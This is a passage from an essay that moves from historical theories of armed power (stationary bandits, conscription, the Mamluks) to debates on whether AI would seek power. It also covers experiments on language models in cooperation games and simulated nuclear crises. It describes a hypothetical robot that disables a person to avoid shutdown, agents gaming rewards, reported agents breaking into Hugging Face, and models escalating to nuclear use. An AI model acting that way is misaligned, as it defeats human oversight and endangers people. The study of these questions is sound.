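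The data are a bigger worry. The study relies on the Seshat databank, whose researchers code historical evidence as numbers. A 2019 paper in *Nature*, based on the same databank, reported that complex societies came before belief in moralising gods. In *Historians respond to Whitehouse et al. (2019)*, Slingerland and colleagues (2020) raised serious concerns about the coding. Whitehouse, Turchin and colleagues replied in *A new era in the study of global history is born* that much of the argument was over the roles of research assistants and expert historians. Other critics then found that most of the relevant data points were missing and that the team had treated the gaps as evidence that such beliefs were absent. Using only the observed data reversed the result, according to *Cliodynamics in indexed scientific literature (2003–2026)*, and the *Nature* paper was retracted in 2021.

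The retraction doesn't refute the 2022 study, which concerns a different question and fills gaps by a more standard method, but it does mean the study's result needs checking against data collected by other people. In *The Great Holocene Transformation*, Turchin (2025) argues more broadly that competition between societies drove them to grow and cooperate. Critics have questioned whether the statistical patterns support such causal conclusions. The link between weapons and large states seems believable and fits Tilly's account, but we can infer little from it about how the people with the weapons treat everyone else.

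### Why a settled bandit takes less than everything

In *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development* (1993), the economist Mancur Olson discussed Feng Yuxiang, a Chinese warlord of the 1920s. Feng had conquered his territory and taxed it heavily, yet most of its people apparently preferred him to the bandits he drove off. Olson called those bandits "roving" and Feng a "stationary" bandit. A roving bandit takes whatever he finds because the next gang will take anything he leaves, whereas a bandit who settles down and keeps other thieves out can collect again next year.

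Suppose a village grows 100 sacks of grain when it is untaxed, and one sack fewer for each percentage point of tax, because people have less reason to work.

| Tax rate | Harvest | Ruler takes | Villagers keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| 25% | 75 | 18.75 | 56.25 |
| 50% | 50 | 25 | 25 |
| 75% | 25 | 18.75 | 6.25 |
| 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A ruler who cares only about his own grain takes half the harvest. He'll also build an irrigation ditch if each sack he spends on it adds at least two to the harvest, since he gets one of them. The villagers are much better off than they would be among roving bandits, but they still lose three quarters of what they could have had. They would do better under a larger ruling group. If a group that grew a third of the grain set the tax and kept the proceeds, its best rate would be 25%, because its members would also lose from a smaller harvest.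 Olson used similar reasoning to explain why even a selfish majority should take less than a king.

The ruler has reason to hold back only if he expects to stay in power. At harvest time he could seize all 50 sacks instead of his usual 25, but the villagers would then plant nothing. If p is the chance each year that he will still be in charge a year later, taking 25 sacks every harvest brings him an average of 25/(1 − p) sacks over his rule, which is at least 50 only if p is at least one half. A ruler who will probably fall within the year therefore gains more by taking everything, just as a player in a repeated game gains more by defecting when the game will probably end soon. Olson thought this gave subjects a selfish reason to mean it when they said "long live the king".

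The economist Tyler Cowen objected in Marginal Revolution's *Are stationary bandits better?* (2006) that Olson's ruler behaves like a profit-maximiser, whereas real stationary bandits included Stalin and Mao. Stalin's seizures of grain helped cause a famine that killed millions of the people he was taxing. Olson did allow for rulers who want armies and prestige more than palaces. But a ruler who wants to remake society, or to break a class of people he distrusts, may be willing to lose the harvest. Olson's argument explains why a greedy ruler with a secure army would leave his subjects something, but it doesn't show that secure rulers are good for their subjects.

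### A bargain among the armed

Olson's bandit rules alone, but most rulers have had to share their country with others who had soldiers. In *Violence and Social Orders* (2009), the economists Douglass North and John Wallis and the political scientist Barry Weingast argue that powerful people in most societies have kept the peace by granting one another privileges, such as land, offices and trading monopolies. Fighting would destroy much of the income from these privileges, so each has a reason not to fight.

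Suppose two lords each collect 40 coins a year from their estates and monopolies. A war would ruin trade and leave only 50 coins a year for the winner. If they are equally strong, each can expect 25 from fighting, so both prefer peace. But if one hires enough men to have a 90% chance of winning, he can expect 45. Peace now requires the other lord to give up at least 5 coins' worth of privileges a year, which he should accept, because he can expect only 5 from a war.

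Privileges therefore have to follow changes in armed strength. Abolishing a monopoly held by a general's brother could start a war, even though the monopoly may look like plain corruption. On this view, order first comes from a bargain among armed men, and a true monopoly of force comes much later. North and his colleagues thought a society could move beyond such bargains once it had reliable law among the elite, organisations that outlived their founders and political control of the army. They counted only about 25 countries that had done so, with some 15% of the world's people.

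Their theory is hard to test, because the best evidence that privileges match armed strength is often the absence of fighting. Still, Olson reached a similar conclusion from a different starting point. He thought autocracy gives way to shared rule when no leader can overpower the rest and their followers live too intermixed for each leader to rule a separate territory. After the English civil wars, no faction could defeat all the others, so in 1689 they settled for a parliament that included them all, with independent judges to protect them from one another.

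### Soldiers and votes

A bargain of this kind protects people whose resistance is dangerous or whose help somebody needs. If rulers need more soldiers, they may have to include more people in the bargain. The sociologist Stanislav Andreski argued in *Military Organization and Society* (1954) that inequality tends to shrink as the share of a population serving as soldiers rises. He called this share the military participation ratio.

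The more soldiers a ruler needs, the less he can give each one. Suppose 100,000 peasant families each produce 5 sacks of grain more than they need. If 1,000 armoured horsemen can hold the country, each can live like a lord on 500 sacks. If it takes 50,000 foot soldiers, each gets only 10. An army that size can't be a nobility, and most of its men must come from the peasant families. The ruler has to offer them something else, perhaps lower dues or a say in government, unless he can force them to serve.

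Athens is the classic case of armed force shaping who rules. In the 480s BCE it built about 200 triremes, warships with some 170 rowers each. Filling them all took about 34,000 men, more than the 30,000 citizens Herodotus gave for the city. Later in the century, an anonymous Athenian who disliked democracy conceded that the poor deserved their influence because they rowed the ships that made the city strong. When Athens ran short of rowers in 406 BCE, it used slaves and freed them afterwards. The main democratic reforms had begun in 508 BCE, before the fleet was built, so the fleet can't have created Athenian democracy, but it may have helped poorer citizens gain a larger part in it. Even then, most people in Athens had no vote. *Democracy Dies With The Rifleman*, a forum essay on weapons and political systems, puts citizens at 10 to 20% of residents.

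Modern reformers openly argued that men who bore arms should have the vote. Swedish campaigners demanded "one man, one rifle, one vote" around the time the country introduced general conscription in 1901, and most men could vote by 1911. Britain gave the vote to nearly all men over 21 in 1918, and to servicemen from the age of 19.

Counterexamples are just as easy to find. One commenter on *Democracy Dies With The Rifleman* objects that democracy did not follow after pikes and guns ended the dominance of mounted knights by about 1500. The Swiss had both pikemen and popular assemblies, but foreign kings simply hired Swiss pikemen. Russia introduced general conscription in 1874 and had no elected national parliament until 1906. The Soviet Union put more than 30 million people in uniform during the Second World War without weakening the Communist Party's hold on power. Eritrea has had conscription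 for decades and has never held a national election.

Statistical studies partly support the idea. *The Conscription of Wealth* (2010), by Kenneth Scheve and David Stasavage, found that countries that raised mass armies in the First World War increased taxes on the rich much more than countries that stayed out of the war. This fits Andreski's claim about inequality. Adam Przeworski's *Conquered or Granted?* (2009) found that, around the world, signs of revolutionary threat predicted when poorer men gained the vote. Women seemed to gain it because parties hoped this would help them win elections.

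Przeworski's finding suggests why conscript dictatorships are possible. A conscript carries a rifle only under the eye of officers, and he hands it back when he leaves. If the government can punish him for refusing to serve, it needs his body but not his goodwill. Large armies seem to give ordinary people more influence where rulers need them to fight willingly, or where the men could organise against the government. (Armies that need few people at all are a separate problem.)

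### When soldiers refuse

Unarmed crowds have often brought down governments that had plenty of soldiers. Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan, in *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011), compared 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006 that tried to overthrow a government, expel an occupier or secede. Nonviolent campaigns succeeded 53% of the time and violent ones 26%. The nonviolent campaigns were also larger, averaging about 200,000 participants compared with 50,000 for the violent ones.

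These figures make it hard to argue that the side with more weapons always wins, but they don't prove that a rebel army would double its chances by putting down its guns. People may take up arms only where peaceful protest looks hopeless, and protests that a government crushes early may never grow large enough to count as campaigns.

La Boétie said that a tyrant has only the hands his subjects lend him. The most important of those subjects are the ones who carry weapons. Chenoweth and Stephan found that campaigns were much more likely to succeed when soldiers or police changed sides. In the Philippines in 1986, the defence minister and a senior general turned against President Ferdinand Marcos. Huge crowds surrounded their bases, troops declined to attack through them, and Marcos fled. In Beijing in 1989, General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Tiananmen Square.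 His refusal had little effect because the government replaced him and other units obeyed. They killed hundreds of people at the very least.

Unarmed campaigns often win by changing whom the soldiers obey, so their success shows the limits of weapons more than the limits of armed force. Strikes can also work by cutting off a government's money.

In a 2020 article, Chenoweth reported that fewer than 34% of nonviolent campaigns had succeeded since 2010, down from about 65% in the 1990s. Violent campaigns did even worse, at 8%. Chenoweth noted that recent nonviolent campaigns had been smaller, peaking at about 1.3% of the population compared with 2.7% in the 1990s, and had relied more on street marches than on strikes. Governments had also learned from earlier revolutions. But defections still matter. In 2024 Bangladesh's generals decided not to fire on civilians to enforce a curfew, and the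 prime minister, Sheikh Hasina, fled the country. In Myanmar the army held together against mass protests in 2021 and stayed in power.

A ruler who fears such refusals can recruit men with no ties to the crowd. *Democracy Dies With The Rifleman* describes the old practice of staffing a police force from a different ethnic group. Bahrain's Sunni rulers had recruited many Sunni foreigners into their security forces before a mostly Shia protest movement rose against them in 2011. Those forces stayed loyal, and Saudi troops came to support them.

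### The Mamluks

Muslim rulers had taken this idea much further by buying their soldiers. A mamluk, which means "owned", was usually a boy from the steppe north of the Black Sea or from the Caucasus. Dealers sold him to a sultan or commander, who had him converted to Islam and trained as a cavalryman. He had no relatives in the country and owed his career to his master. Masters normally freed their mamluks at the end of training, but expected them to remain loyal.

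In the 1240s al-Salih Ayyub, the sultan of Egypt, bought perhaps a thousand of these boys and housed them on an island in the Nile. The law treated such men as property until somebody freed them. According to a later biographer, a judge in Cairo decided that several of the sultan's commanders had never been legally freed. The judge put them up for auction, and they could go free only after the treasury received the money.

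Al-Salih died in 1249, while a French crusading army was invading Egypt. His mamluks helped defeat the French, but his son and heir, Turanshah, began giving the best posts to his own followers. In May 1250 the mamluks killed him. They had been loyal to al-Salih, who had bought and trained them, and to one another, but that loyalty did not pass to Turanshah. They first put al-Salih's widow, Shajar al-Durr, a former slave herself, on the throne. Within months one of the commanders, Aybak, had replaced her.

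Men who had been bought and sold as slaves now owned much of Egypt's land revenue and could buy slaves of their own. Ibrahim, Suleiman's grand vizier, had also begun as a slave and risen as high, but his troops would not have followed him against the sultan. The difference was mainly in whom the troops would follow, and hardly in intelligence or legal rank.

Even so, the new rulers cared about appearing legitimate. Baybars had taken part in killing Turanshah and became sultan in 1260 by murdering another sultan. He then set up a member of the old caliphs' family in Cairo, who formally granted him authority. The mamluks kept buying slave boys because they generally excluded their own freeborn sons from the elite regiments. They held Egypt until 1517, when they lost it to an Ottoman army whose best infantry, the janissaries, were the sultan's slaves.

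## Whether intelligence would give a machine a drive to dominate

The mamluks took Egypt because they wanted what armed men usually want, such as land, rank and safety from rivals. An intelligent machine in their position might want none of these things. Zador and LeCun argued this in their 2019 Scientific American essay. Steven Pinker had made much the same case in 2018 in Popular Science's *We’re told to fear robots*, which he adapted from his book *Enlightenment Now*. The argument runs as follows:

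1. Intelligence is the ability to find means to a goal. It doesn't supply the goal.
2. People have an urge to dominate because natural selection, which is a competition, favoured it in their ancestors.
3. Machines come from design and not from natural selection.
4. Intelligence alone will therefore not give a machine that urge.

Zador and LeCun compare intelligence to horns, which help an animal win fights but don't make it want to fight. Pinker thinks a designed machine could just as easily be selfless as domineering, and gives the example of the shmoos, comic-strip creatures who happily barbecue themselves for people to eat.

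Most of their opponents accept the first premise. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who did much to spread the fear of powerful machines, calls his version the orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. His usual example is a brilliant machine that cares only about making paperclips. Bostrom and Pinker therefore agree that intelligence doesn't make an agent want power for its own sake. The dispute is about whether a machine would want power as a means to its other goals.

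### Fetching the coffee

The AI researcher Steve Omohundro in 2008 and Bostrom in 2012 argued that intelligence would give a machine a drive to dominate. Their thesis, called instrumental convergence, is that agents with very different final goals have reason to seek the same means. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) lists the usual candidates for these means, including survival, resources, information and keeping one's present goals. For example, a machine whose goal is to make paperclips will end up with fewer of them if somebody switches it off or changes its goal.

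The computer scientist Stuart Russell gives the example of a robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee. Someone nearby might switch it off, and the robot has a button that disables that person. If the chance of being switched off is 1%, the coffee arrives 99% of the time when the robot leaves the person alone and every time when it presses the button. The robot therefore presses the button, and it needs no hatred or survival instinct to do so.

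Russell put this to LeCun in a 2019 Facebook argument, which *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* records. LeCun's best reply was that designers can build safeguards into the goal itself. If the coffee earns the robot 1 point and disabling a person loses it 0.5, the robot leaves the person alone, because pressing the button would gain it only 0.01. LeCun compared a machine without such safeguards to a car without brakes, and asked why anyone would be stupid enough to build one.

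But the penalty has to be large enough for the task. If success is worth 100 points, a 1% risk of shutdown lowers the robot's expected score by one point, and a penalty of 0.5 no longer stops it. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, calls this kind of failure "rapid swamping". A penalty also covers only what the designers thought of. Zador suggested that an all-powerful robot needn't kill anyone, since it could put a force field around its off switch instead. Russell answered that a robot nobody can switch off is one of the things he wants to avoid.

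LeCun also said that the robot's reason to survive disappears once it has delivered the coffee, but this isn't true of an open-ended goal such as making money on the stock market. He thought instrumental goals drive behaviour much more weakly than built-in ones, yet most adults spend much of their lives earning wages, which nobody has an instinct to do. He also proposed building specialised machines to stop any that went wrong, and expected the specialised machines to win if they had similar computing power. They might, but somebody would have to give them the right goals too.

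Finally, LeCun said that people could correct a bad goal once they saw its effects, as they do when they pass laws to govern companies. He gave the example of Facebook, his employer, which had stopped maximising clicks some years before. Russell cited the same case as evidence for his side, because clever people had put the wrong goal into a system that reached billions. The mistake was real, but Facebook could correct it because its software could not resist. A machine that could foresee the correction would have a reason to prevent it, unless its designers had found a way to make it accept changes.

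Yoshua Bengio, another leading AI researcher, suggested that LeCun and Zador would be satisfied with a 99.9% chance of getting machines' goals right, while Russell would not accept even the remaining 0.1% risk of a final catastrophe. The AI researcher Alexander Turner, writing as TurnTrout, complained in *Review of Debate on Instrumental Convergence* that nobody had discussed the central question of how likely it is that seeking power is a machine's best course, or that a machine would learn to seek it.

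### What the power-seeking theorem proves

Turner had worked on the first half of that question in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019). The paper models the world as a finite set of states with fixed rules for moving between them. A goal assigns a reward to each state, and the agent always chooses the best course for its goal.

Suppose an agent can either let people switch it off for good or keep running and settle in one of three rooms. There are 24 ways to assign four different rewards to these four end states, and shutdown gets the highest reward in 6 of them. An agent that maximizes its long-run average reward will therefore avoid shutdown in the other 18. With a thousand rooms, shutdown would be best in only about one in a thousand of the possible assignments.

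Turner and colleagues measure power as the reward an agent could get on average across many possible goals. If each reward is a random number between 0 and 1, an agent stuck in shutdown can expect 0.5, and one that can choose the best of three rooms can expect 0.75. They prove more generally that if one choice leads to every kind of lasting outcome that another does, plus others, most ways of assigning rewards favour the first. The agent doesn't have to value survival for this to hold. In the video game Pac-Man, most goals make it best to avoid the ghosts, including goals unrelated to the game's score.

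The mathematics is not in dispute, but the theorem covers only agents that choose perfectly in a world they can fully observe. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that learned behaviour is rarely perfect, and they only conjecture that such agents would gather resources at others' expense. Even in the model, more power isn't always the better choice. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), gives an example in which the move that brings more power (0.75 against 0.67) is best for only a third of randomly drawn goals.

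Thorstad doubts that we can learn much about real machines by counting goals. Suppose designers replace the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a hundred connected states that the agent can never leave and where it only counts sheep. By the same counting, the agent would now choose Dreamland over the three rooms about 97% of the time, and the danger would be easy to remove. One could object that a sensible agent would see that all hundred states are much the same, but then the number of states would no longer predict what the agent will do, and the argument about shutdown relied on that number. The counting also assumes that goals are drawn at random, which is not how developers choose them.

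Thorstad also argues that an agent won't necessarily do whatever it takes to gain power just because power is useful to it. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he were sure to get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. His argument is a good answer to the claim that a takeover is inevitable. But it also means that safety depends on the machine having something like Thorstad's scruples, which is what Russell was worried about.

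Tarsney defends a weaker version of instrumental convergence. He proves that an agent's options often can't be ranked by power without knowing its goals. For example, suppose there are four possible outcomes. One option lets the agent rule out any one of them, leaving the other three equally likely. Another lets it give any one outcome a one-in-two chance, leaving the others with a one-in-six chance each. An agent that cares only about avoiding one outcome prefers the first option, while an agent that cares only about achieving one outcome prefers the second.

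Near-total control, by contrast, would help with almost any goal. Tarsney concludes that instrumental convergence may predict little about machines in a world of many rivals, where grabbing power is risky, but more about a machine with a good chance of overpowering everyone. He adds that one agent's power need not come at another's expense. If friends ordering pizza would all go along with any suggestion, each has complete power over the toppings. Conflict arises when they want different things and won't give way.

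### Would a very intelligent machine become moral?

Some people hope that a machine intelligent enough to take over would also be wise enough not to. The orthogonality thesis, which holds that a mind of any intelligence could have almost any goal, doesn't rule this out. *Informal Safety Guarantees for Simulated Optimizers Through Extrapolation from Partial Simulations* (2024) points out that the thesis concerns which minds are possible, not which ones people are likely to build. The case for that possibility is quite strong. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that if a system can work out how many paperclips each action would produce, somebody can connect it to a machine that carries out whichever action would produce the most.

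*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) rejects the orthogonality thesis and calls the paperclip story highly unrealistic because the story assumes an absolute separation between intelligence and values. Pinker objects that the machine in the story is brilliant enough to rearrange matter but too stupid to understand a request. He considers balancing conflicting goals and working out what a speaker means to be part of intelligence. *SciFi-Benchmark* (2025) tested language models on dilemmas from science fiction and reports that the models' grasp of ethics and human intentions seems to count against the thesis.

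These are good reasons to expect fewer paperclip-style blunders. But a machine could understand what people want without wanting it too, just as a swindler often understands his victim's wishes very well without sharing them.

A bolder argument starts from moral realism, the view that some acts are right or wrong whatever anyone thinks of them. *Against Coercion* (2026) suggests that if moral truths are real in the way mathematical truths are, there is a decent chance that people and machines will come to agree on them. The argument requires that intelligence lead the machine to the moral truth and that the truth then move it to act. The second step is weaker. *Against Coercion* notes that moral laws, unlike physical laws, can be broken, so a machine might know that an act was wrong and do it anyway. Philosophers have long disagreed about whether a person can sincerely judge an act wrong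 and feel no reluctance to do it.

Even a moral machine might not leave people in charge. According to *Against Coercion*, it would follow the moral truth whether or not its designers liked the result. If it decided that the slaughter of billions of animals a year was an atrocity, it might take control to stop it, which would still be domination, even for a good cause.

Pinker's theory of how reason makes people peaceful is of little help here, because it applies only to reasoners who care about their own well-being and live among others who can affect it. If Pinker is right that a machine need not have drives of its own, it may not care about its well-being, and would then have no need to ask others not to hurt it.

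People would have some hold over the machine as long as it needed them. Pinker quotes the computer scientist Ramez Naam, who points out that a machine that designs a better chip still has to get it made, which takes factories, energy and materials from around the world. A machine that was far stronger than people and could run the factories itself would have as little to fear from us as the British-led army had from the Sudanese at Omdurman. It might spare us, but only if its goals gave it a reason to.

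### Staff who are cleverer than their boss

LeCun compares smarter machines to human advisers. In a post quoted in Harrison Dupré's *Meta’s Head of AI Has Some Interesting Beliefs About Dominance and Submission*, he observed that political, business and military leaders often have advisers smarter than themselves. He asked why anyone should feel threatened by leading smarter machines, and said that AI assistants would have "hardwired drives to submit and not dominate". He still holds this view, and in *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026) he predicts that AI will work like a staff of research assistants and that "we will still be their boss". In February 2026 he told an audience in India that everyone would soon manage such a staff, according to Digital Watch's *Fireside Conversation* (2026).

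He is right that clever people usually don't overthrow their bosses. Swedish doctors score higher on intelligence tests than Swedish members of parliament, yet they show no sign of trying to seize power. But having little desire for power is only one of the things that keep an adviser obedient.

| What restrains a clever adviser | Would it restrain a machine? |
|---|---|
| Pay | Only if the machine wants something its owner can withhold |
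| Law | It can punish the owner, but prison means nothing to software |
| Replaceability | Yes, while people can switch the machine off and manage without it |
| Shared values | As far as its developers manage to instil them |
| Force | Yes, while people control the police, the soldiers and the computers |

An adviser also has only one pair of hands. To take over a ministry he would need help from colleagues who might report him, which is the coordination problem that Hume thought helped keep unpopular rulers in place. A thousand copies of one AI model might not have the same difficulty, because each would have a good idea of what the others would do. (If the model were loyal, the copies would presumably be loyal too.)

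The mamluks were capable subordinates too, but they were the army, so nobody could force them to remain subordinate. LeCun's comparison therefore applies best to an adviser whose employer could dismiss him, jail him or do without him.

LeCun could reply that pay and prisons don't matter if engineers build the machines to be submissive. Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI* reports that he expects future systems to pursue set objectives within built-in guardrails, and that he compares the problem to making aeroplanes safe. But this argument depends on the engineering succeeding, and the fact that presidents have clever advisers is no evidence that it will.

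### What training might add

The third premise, that machines did not go through natural selection, is still true, but it supports the argument less than it did in 2019. Developers now train language models to predict enormous amounts of text, nearly all of it written by people, who are themselves products of natural selection. To predict that text well, a model has to learn how people bargain, bluff and try to stay in office. It could then reproduce this behavior without having inherited the urges behind it.

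Developers then train the model further by rewarding some of its behaviour, which is another kind of selection. It favours whatever scores well, and that may not be what the developers intended. Thorstad describes a simple agent that learned to open chests with keys. Where keys were plentiful, it collected them and ignored the chests. Another agent, rewarded for seeing fewer dry tomato plants, put a bucket over its head. Similarly, if a model is rewarded only for finishing long tasks, training might favour habits that keep people from interrupting it.

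Thorstad thinks capable language models are much less likely to go wrong like this. He asked GPT-4o whether it would give every living person tumours to cure cancer faster, and it refused for sensible moral reasons. That is some evidence that it understood the instruction as a person would, but weaker evidence about how a model would act, since a job applicant who says stealing is wrong may still steal.

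In *What Does AI Want?*, the philosopher Maarten Boudry raises the more basic objection that present systems don't have goals in the sense that matters. An animal has lasting drives tied to a self that it tries to preserve, whereas a program has a narrow target that lapses when the task ends, and a language model does nothing when nobody is using it. Boudry thinks a model only appears to deceive people, much as a chatbot that declares its love only appears to feel it. The model's future doesn't depend on whether the lie succeeds. He regards today's models as domesticated, like dogs, because people keep the ones they like. He would worry about programs that copied themselves freely over millions of generations, and he supports a ban on releasing them.

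Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, disagrees. He told Quanta Magazine, for its essay *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?*, that any sufficiently intelligent agent that can set itself subgoals will realise that it has to survive to achieve the goals people gave it. In the essay, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell replies that a person asked to fetch coffee doesn't start hoarding resources and guarding against interruption. The cognitive scientist Ezequiel Di Paolo argues that survival can't be a mere subgoal. In his view, a machine that truly cared about surviving would need something like a living body, which falls apart unless it maintains itself, and it would put its own existence ahead of the tasks people gave it.

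Russell's robot cares only about coffee and still presses the button, even if Di Paolo is right about what caring requires. Mitchell's example resembles Thorstad's bank because people who fetch coffee have many other values and little at stake. She also accepts that a system with access to your bank account could do catastrophic harm even if it were only playing a role.

Boudry's objection is strongest against a machine that keeps a secret plan for years. It is weaker against a machine that does something drastic during one long job, because the goal only has to last as long as the job. Some of his readers made a similar point, noting that the length of the tasks agents can manage has been growing quickly and mentioning the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026. Companies also have a commercial reason to build systems with more lasting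 goals, since an assistant can't run a project if its goals don't carry over from one day to the next.

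## How AI models behave in conflicts of interest

People disagree about whether language models have goals of their own, but researchers can still observe what the models do when cooperating would put them at a disadvantage or using force would benefit them. If the claim that reason makes agents more peaceful holds for language models, more capable models should cooperate more and attack less.

A fair test would make one model more capable in steps while keeping its training in how to behave, its prompt, its opponents and the stakes the same. Comparing models from different companies isn't enough, because they differ in training as well as in ability. No study described here runs the full test, but a few come close by changing one thing about a single model.

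### Paying into a common fund

In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) had seven copies of a model play a game together for 15 rounds. In each round, every player received 20 tokens and decided how many to contribute to a common fund. The researchers multiplied the fund by 1.6 and divided it equally, regardless of contribution. If all seven share one fund, a player gets back only 1.6/7, or about 0.23, of each token contributed, so a selfish player contributes nothing. But if everyone contributes all 20 tokens, everyone gets 32 back.

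Each player also chose between a group that allowed rewards and punishments and a group that didn't. A player could spend one token to reward another player with one token or to punish another player by taking three. Players received a further 20 tokens each round. Including these, each player would have earned 52 tokens if everyone cooperated fully and 40 if everyone free-rode.

| Model | Average contribution | Average earnings per round |
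|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 46.8 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 48.1 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 39.8 |
| o3-mini, low reasoning | 9.3 | 43.7 |
| o3-mini, medium reasoning | 11.1 | 41.5 |
| o3-mini, high reasoning | 12.6 | 37.0 |

Llama-3.3-70B, a conventional model from Meta, contributed more than three times as much as OpenAI's o1-mini, a reasoning model (one trained to work through a problem in text before it answers). Llama slightly exceeded the 18.3 tokens that people had contributed in the 2006 experiment on which the researchers based their game. In one explanation, o1-mini wrote that contributing nothing would maximise its own payoff. But all seven players were copies of o1-mini, and they ended up with slightly less than if nobody had contributed or punished anyone.

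This comparison doesn't isolate reasoning, because the two models came from different companies. The o3-mini results are a better test, since they come from one model at three reasoning settings. Its contributions rose with more reasoning, which is the opposite of what the paper's title suggests, but its earnings fell because the players punished one another more. At the high setting, their contributions should have left each player with about 47.5 tokens a round (40 + 0.6 × 12.57), but they kept only 37, so punishment destroyed more than 10 tokens per player a round. More reasoning seems to have made the players contribute more and punish more, although the researchers could afford only one run at the high setting.

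### Newer models and their developers

Those games date from early 2025 and used models that are now old. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models from seven developers on 38 games. The models were about equally good at coordinating and at thinking several moves ahead. But in games such as the prisoner's dilemma, cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% for OpenAI's GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. People cooperate about 37% of the time in a single prisoner's dilemma, though these models played repeatedly. Affonso found that the developer explained more of the variation in cooperation than a model's size, reasoning or generation did.

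Capability alone also can't explain how cooperation changed between model generations. Cooperation fell from 50.3% in OpenAI's GPT-4o Mini to 6.3% in GPT-5 Mini, but rose from 8.3% in Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash to 56.8% in Gemini 3 Flash, even though both companies' models were becoming more capable.

Within a company, however, larger models tended to cooperate more. Anthropic's small Haiku models cooperated about 40% of the time and its larger models about 70%. This difference may not support the claim that reason pacifies, because the two groups faced different opponents. The small models played one another as well as scripted opponents, while the large ones played only scripted opponents. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 92.8% of the time after its opponent had cooperated and 4.5% of the time after a defection. Its overall rate of 71.5% therefore implies that its opponents cooperated in roughly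 three quarters of rounds. Against opponents who cooperated half the time, it would have cooperated about 49% of the time.

A model's developer is also only a rough predictor of its behavior. OpenAI's models alone ranged from 1.5% to 53.7%. Differences between developers probably reflect their training choices, which can change from one version to the next, but Affonso had no access to the training and could only infer this.

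*Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (de Melo, Feng and colleagues, October 2026) compared older conventional models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI with newer reasoning models from the same companies. Each model played a 20-round prisoner's dilemma against scripted partners, some generous and some designed to exploit the model. As a check, the models also played the harmony game, in which a player does better by cooperating whatever the partner does. The newer models cooperated in every round of this game, but the older ones cooperated in only about 60%, apparently because they often copied their partner without accounting for the harm to their own score.

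Better understanding did not greatly increase cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. The newer models cooperated 52% to 57% of the time on average, compared with 57% for Claude 3.5 and 43% for GPT-4o, both older models. The newer models cooperated far more with generous partners (91% of the time) than with exploitative ones (18%). Among people who had played earlier under much the same instructions, choices depended less on the partner's strategy than they did for any of the older models.

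The last round is the most revealing, because the partner can no longer retaliate. With a generous partner, Claude Sonnet 4.6 always cooperated in the last round and GPT-5.2 always defected. Gemini 3 always cooperated if the partner had a good reputation, and otherwise sometimes defected. All three had played the harmony game perfectly, so differences in their training are a more likely explanation than differences in how well they understood the payoffs.

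Affonso found a similar split between models. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57% of the time in the last of ten rounds, when people typically cooperate 10 to 20% of the time. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in more than half of the earlier rounds and never in the last. That conflicts with how kindly Gemini 3 treated well-regarded partners in de Melo's experiment, perhaps because Affonso's players had no reputations. Training evidently doesn't give a model one fixed way of treating people who can't retaliate.

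De Melo and colleagues warn that their newer models differ from the older ones in size, data and safety training as well as in reasoning. They recommend testing a single model with reasoning on and off.

### When models remember more

*The Memory Curse* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) ran a similar experiment on memory, which developers usually count as an improvement. Copies of each of seven models whose weights anyone can download played four games, including the prisoner's dilemma, for up to 500 rounds. Every round had a 99% chance of being followed by another, so a player who looked ahead had good reason to cooperate. The researchers changed only how many past rounds the players could see.

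Models shown no past rounds tended to defect, and most cooperated far more when shown two. But in 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game, cooperation then declined as the record grew longer. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B cooperated in 92% of prisoner's dilemma rounds when shown the last two rounds and in 21% when shown the last 80. In the other ten combinations, cooperation stayed at 95% or more however long the record was.

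Cooperation seems to start breaking down when one player occasionally defects. The other player retaliates, and a long record keeps both moves visible for many rounds, which makes trust harder to rebuild. When the researchers kept the record just as long but filled it with invented cooperation, much of the real cooperation returned, so the record's length was not the main problem. Cooperation also often held up better when players answered without first writing out their reasoning. Memory is only one part of capability, but here more memory often made the same model less cooperative, even though cooperation would have left it better off.

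### Simulated nuclear crises

As in these games, the losers in the best-known experiment on AI and war lost only points, although its subject was nuclear weapons. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. The models played 21 games, with 329 turns in all. Each turn, both sides assessed the crisis, predicted the other's move, announced an intended action and privately chose an action, which could differ from the one they had announced. The options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

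No model ever chose any of the eight options that conceded something to the other side. The mildest action any model took was to return to the starting position, which the models did 45 times, or in about 7% of choices. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. All-out nuclear war happened three times. Gemini chose it deliberately once, and in the other two cases GPT-5.2 chose something less extreme, but a random accident built into the simulation escalated its choice.

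Deadlines changed how the models behaved. GPT-5.2 lost all four of its open-ended games against other models and typically went no further than nuclear posturing. In games with a deadline, it won six of eight and typically went at least as far as threatening an all-out nuclear attack. A deadline works like the known last round of a prisoner's dilemma, and GPT-5.2 was also the model that always defected in de Melo's last round.

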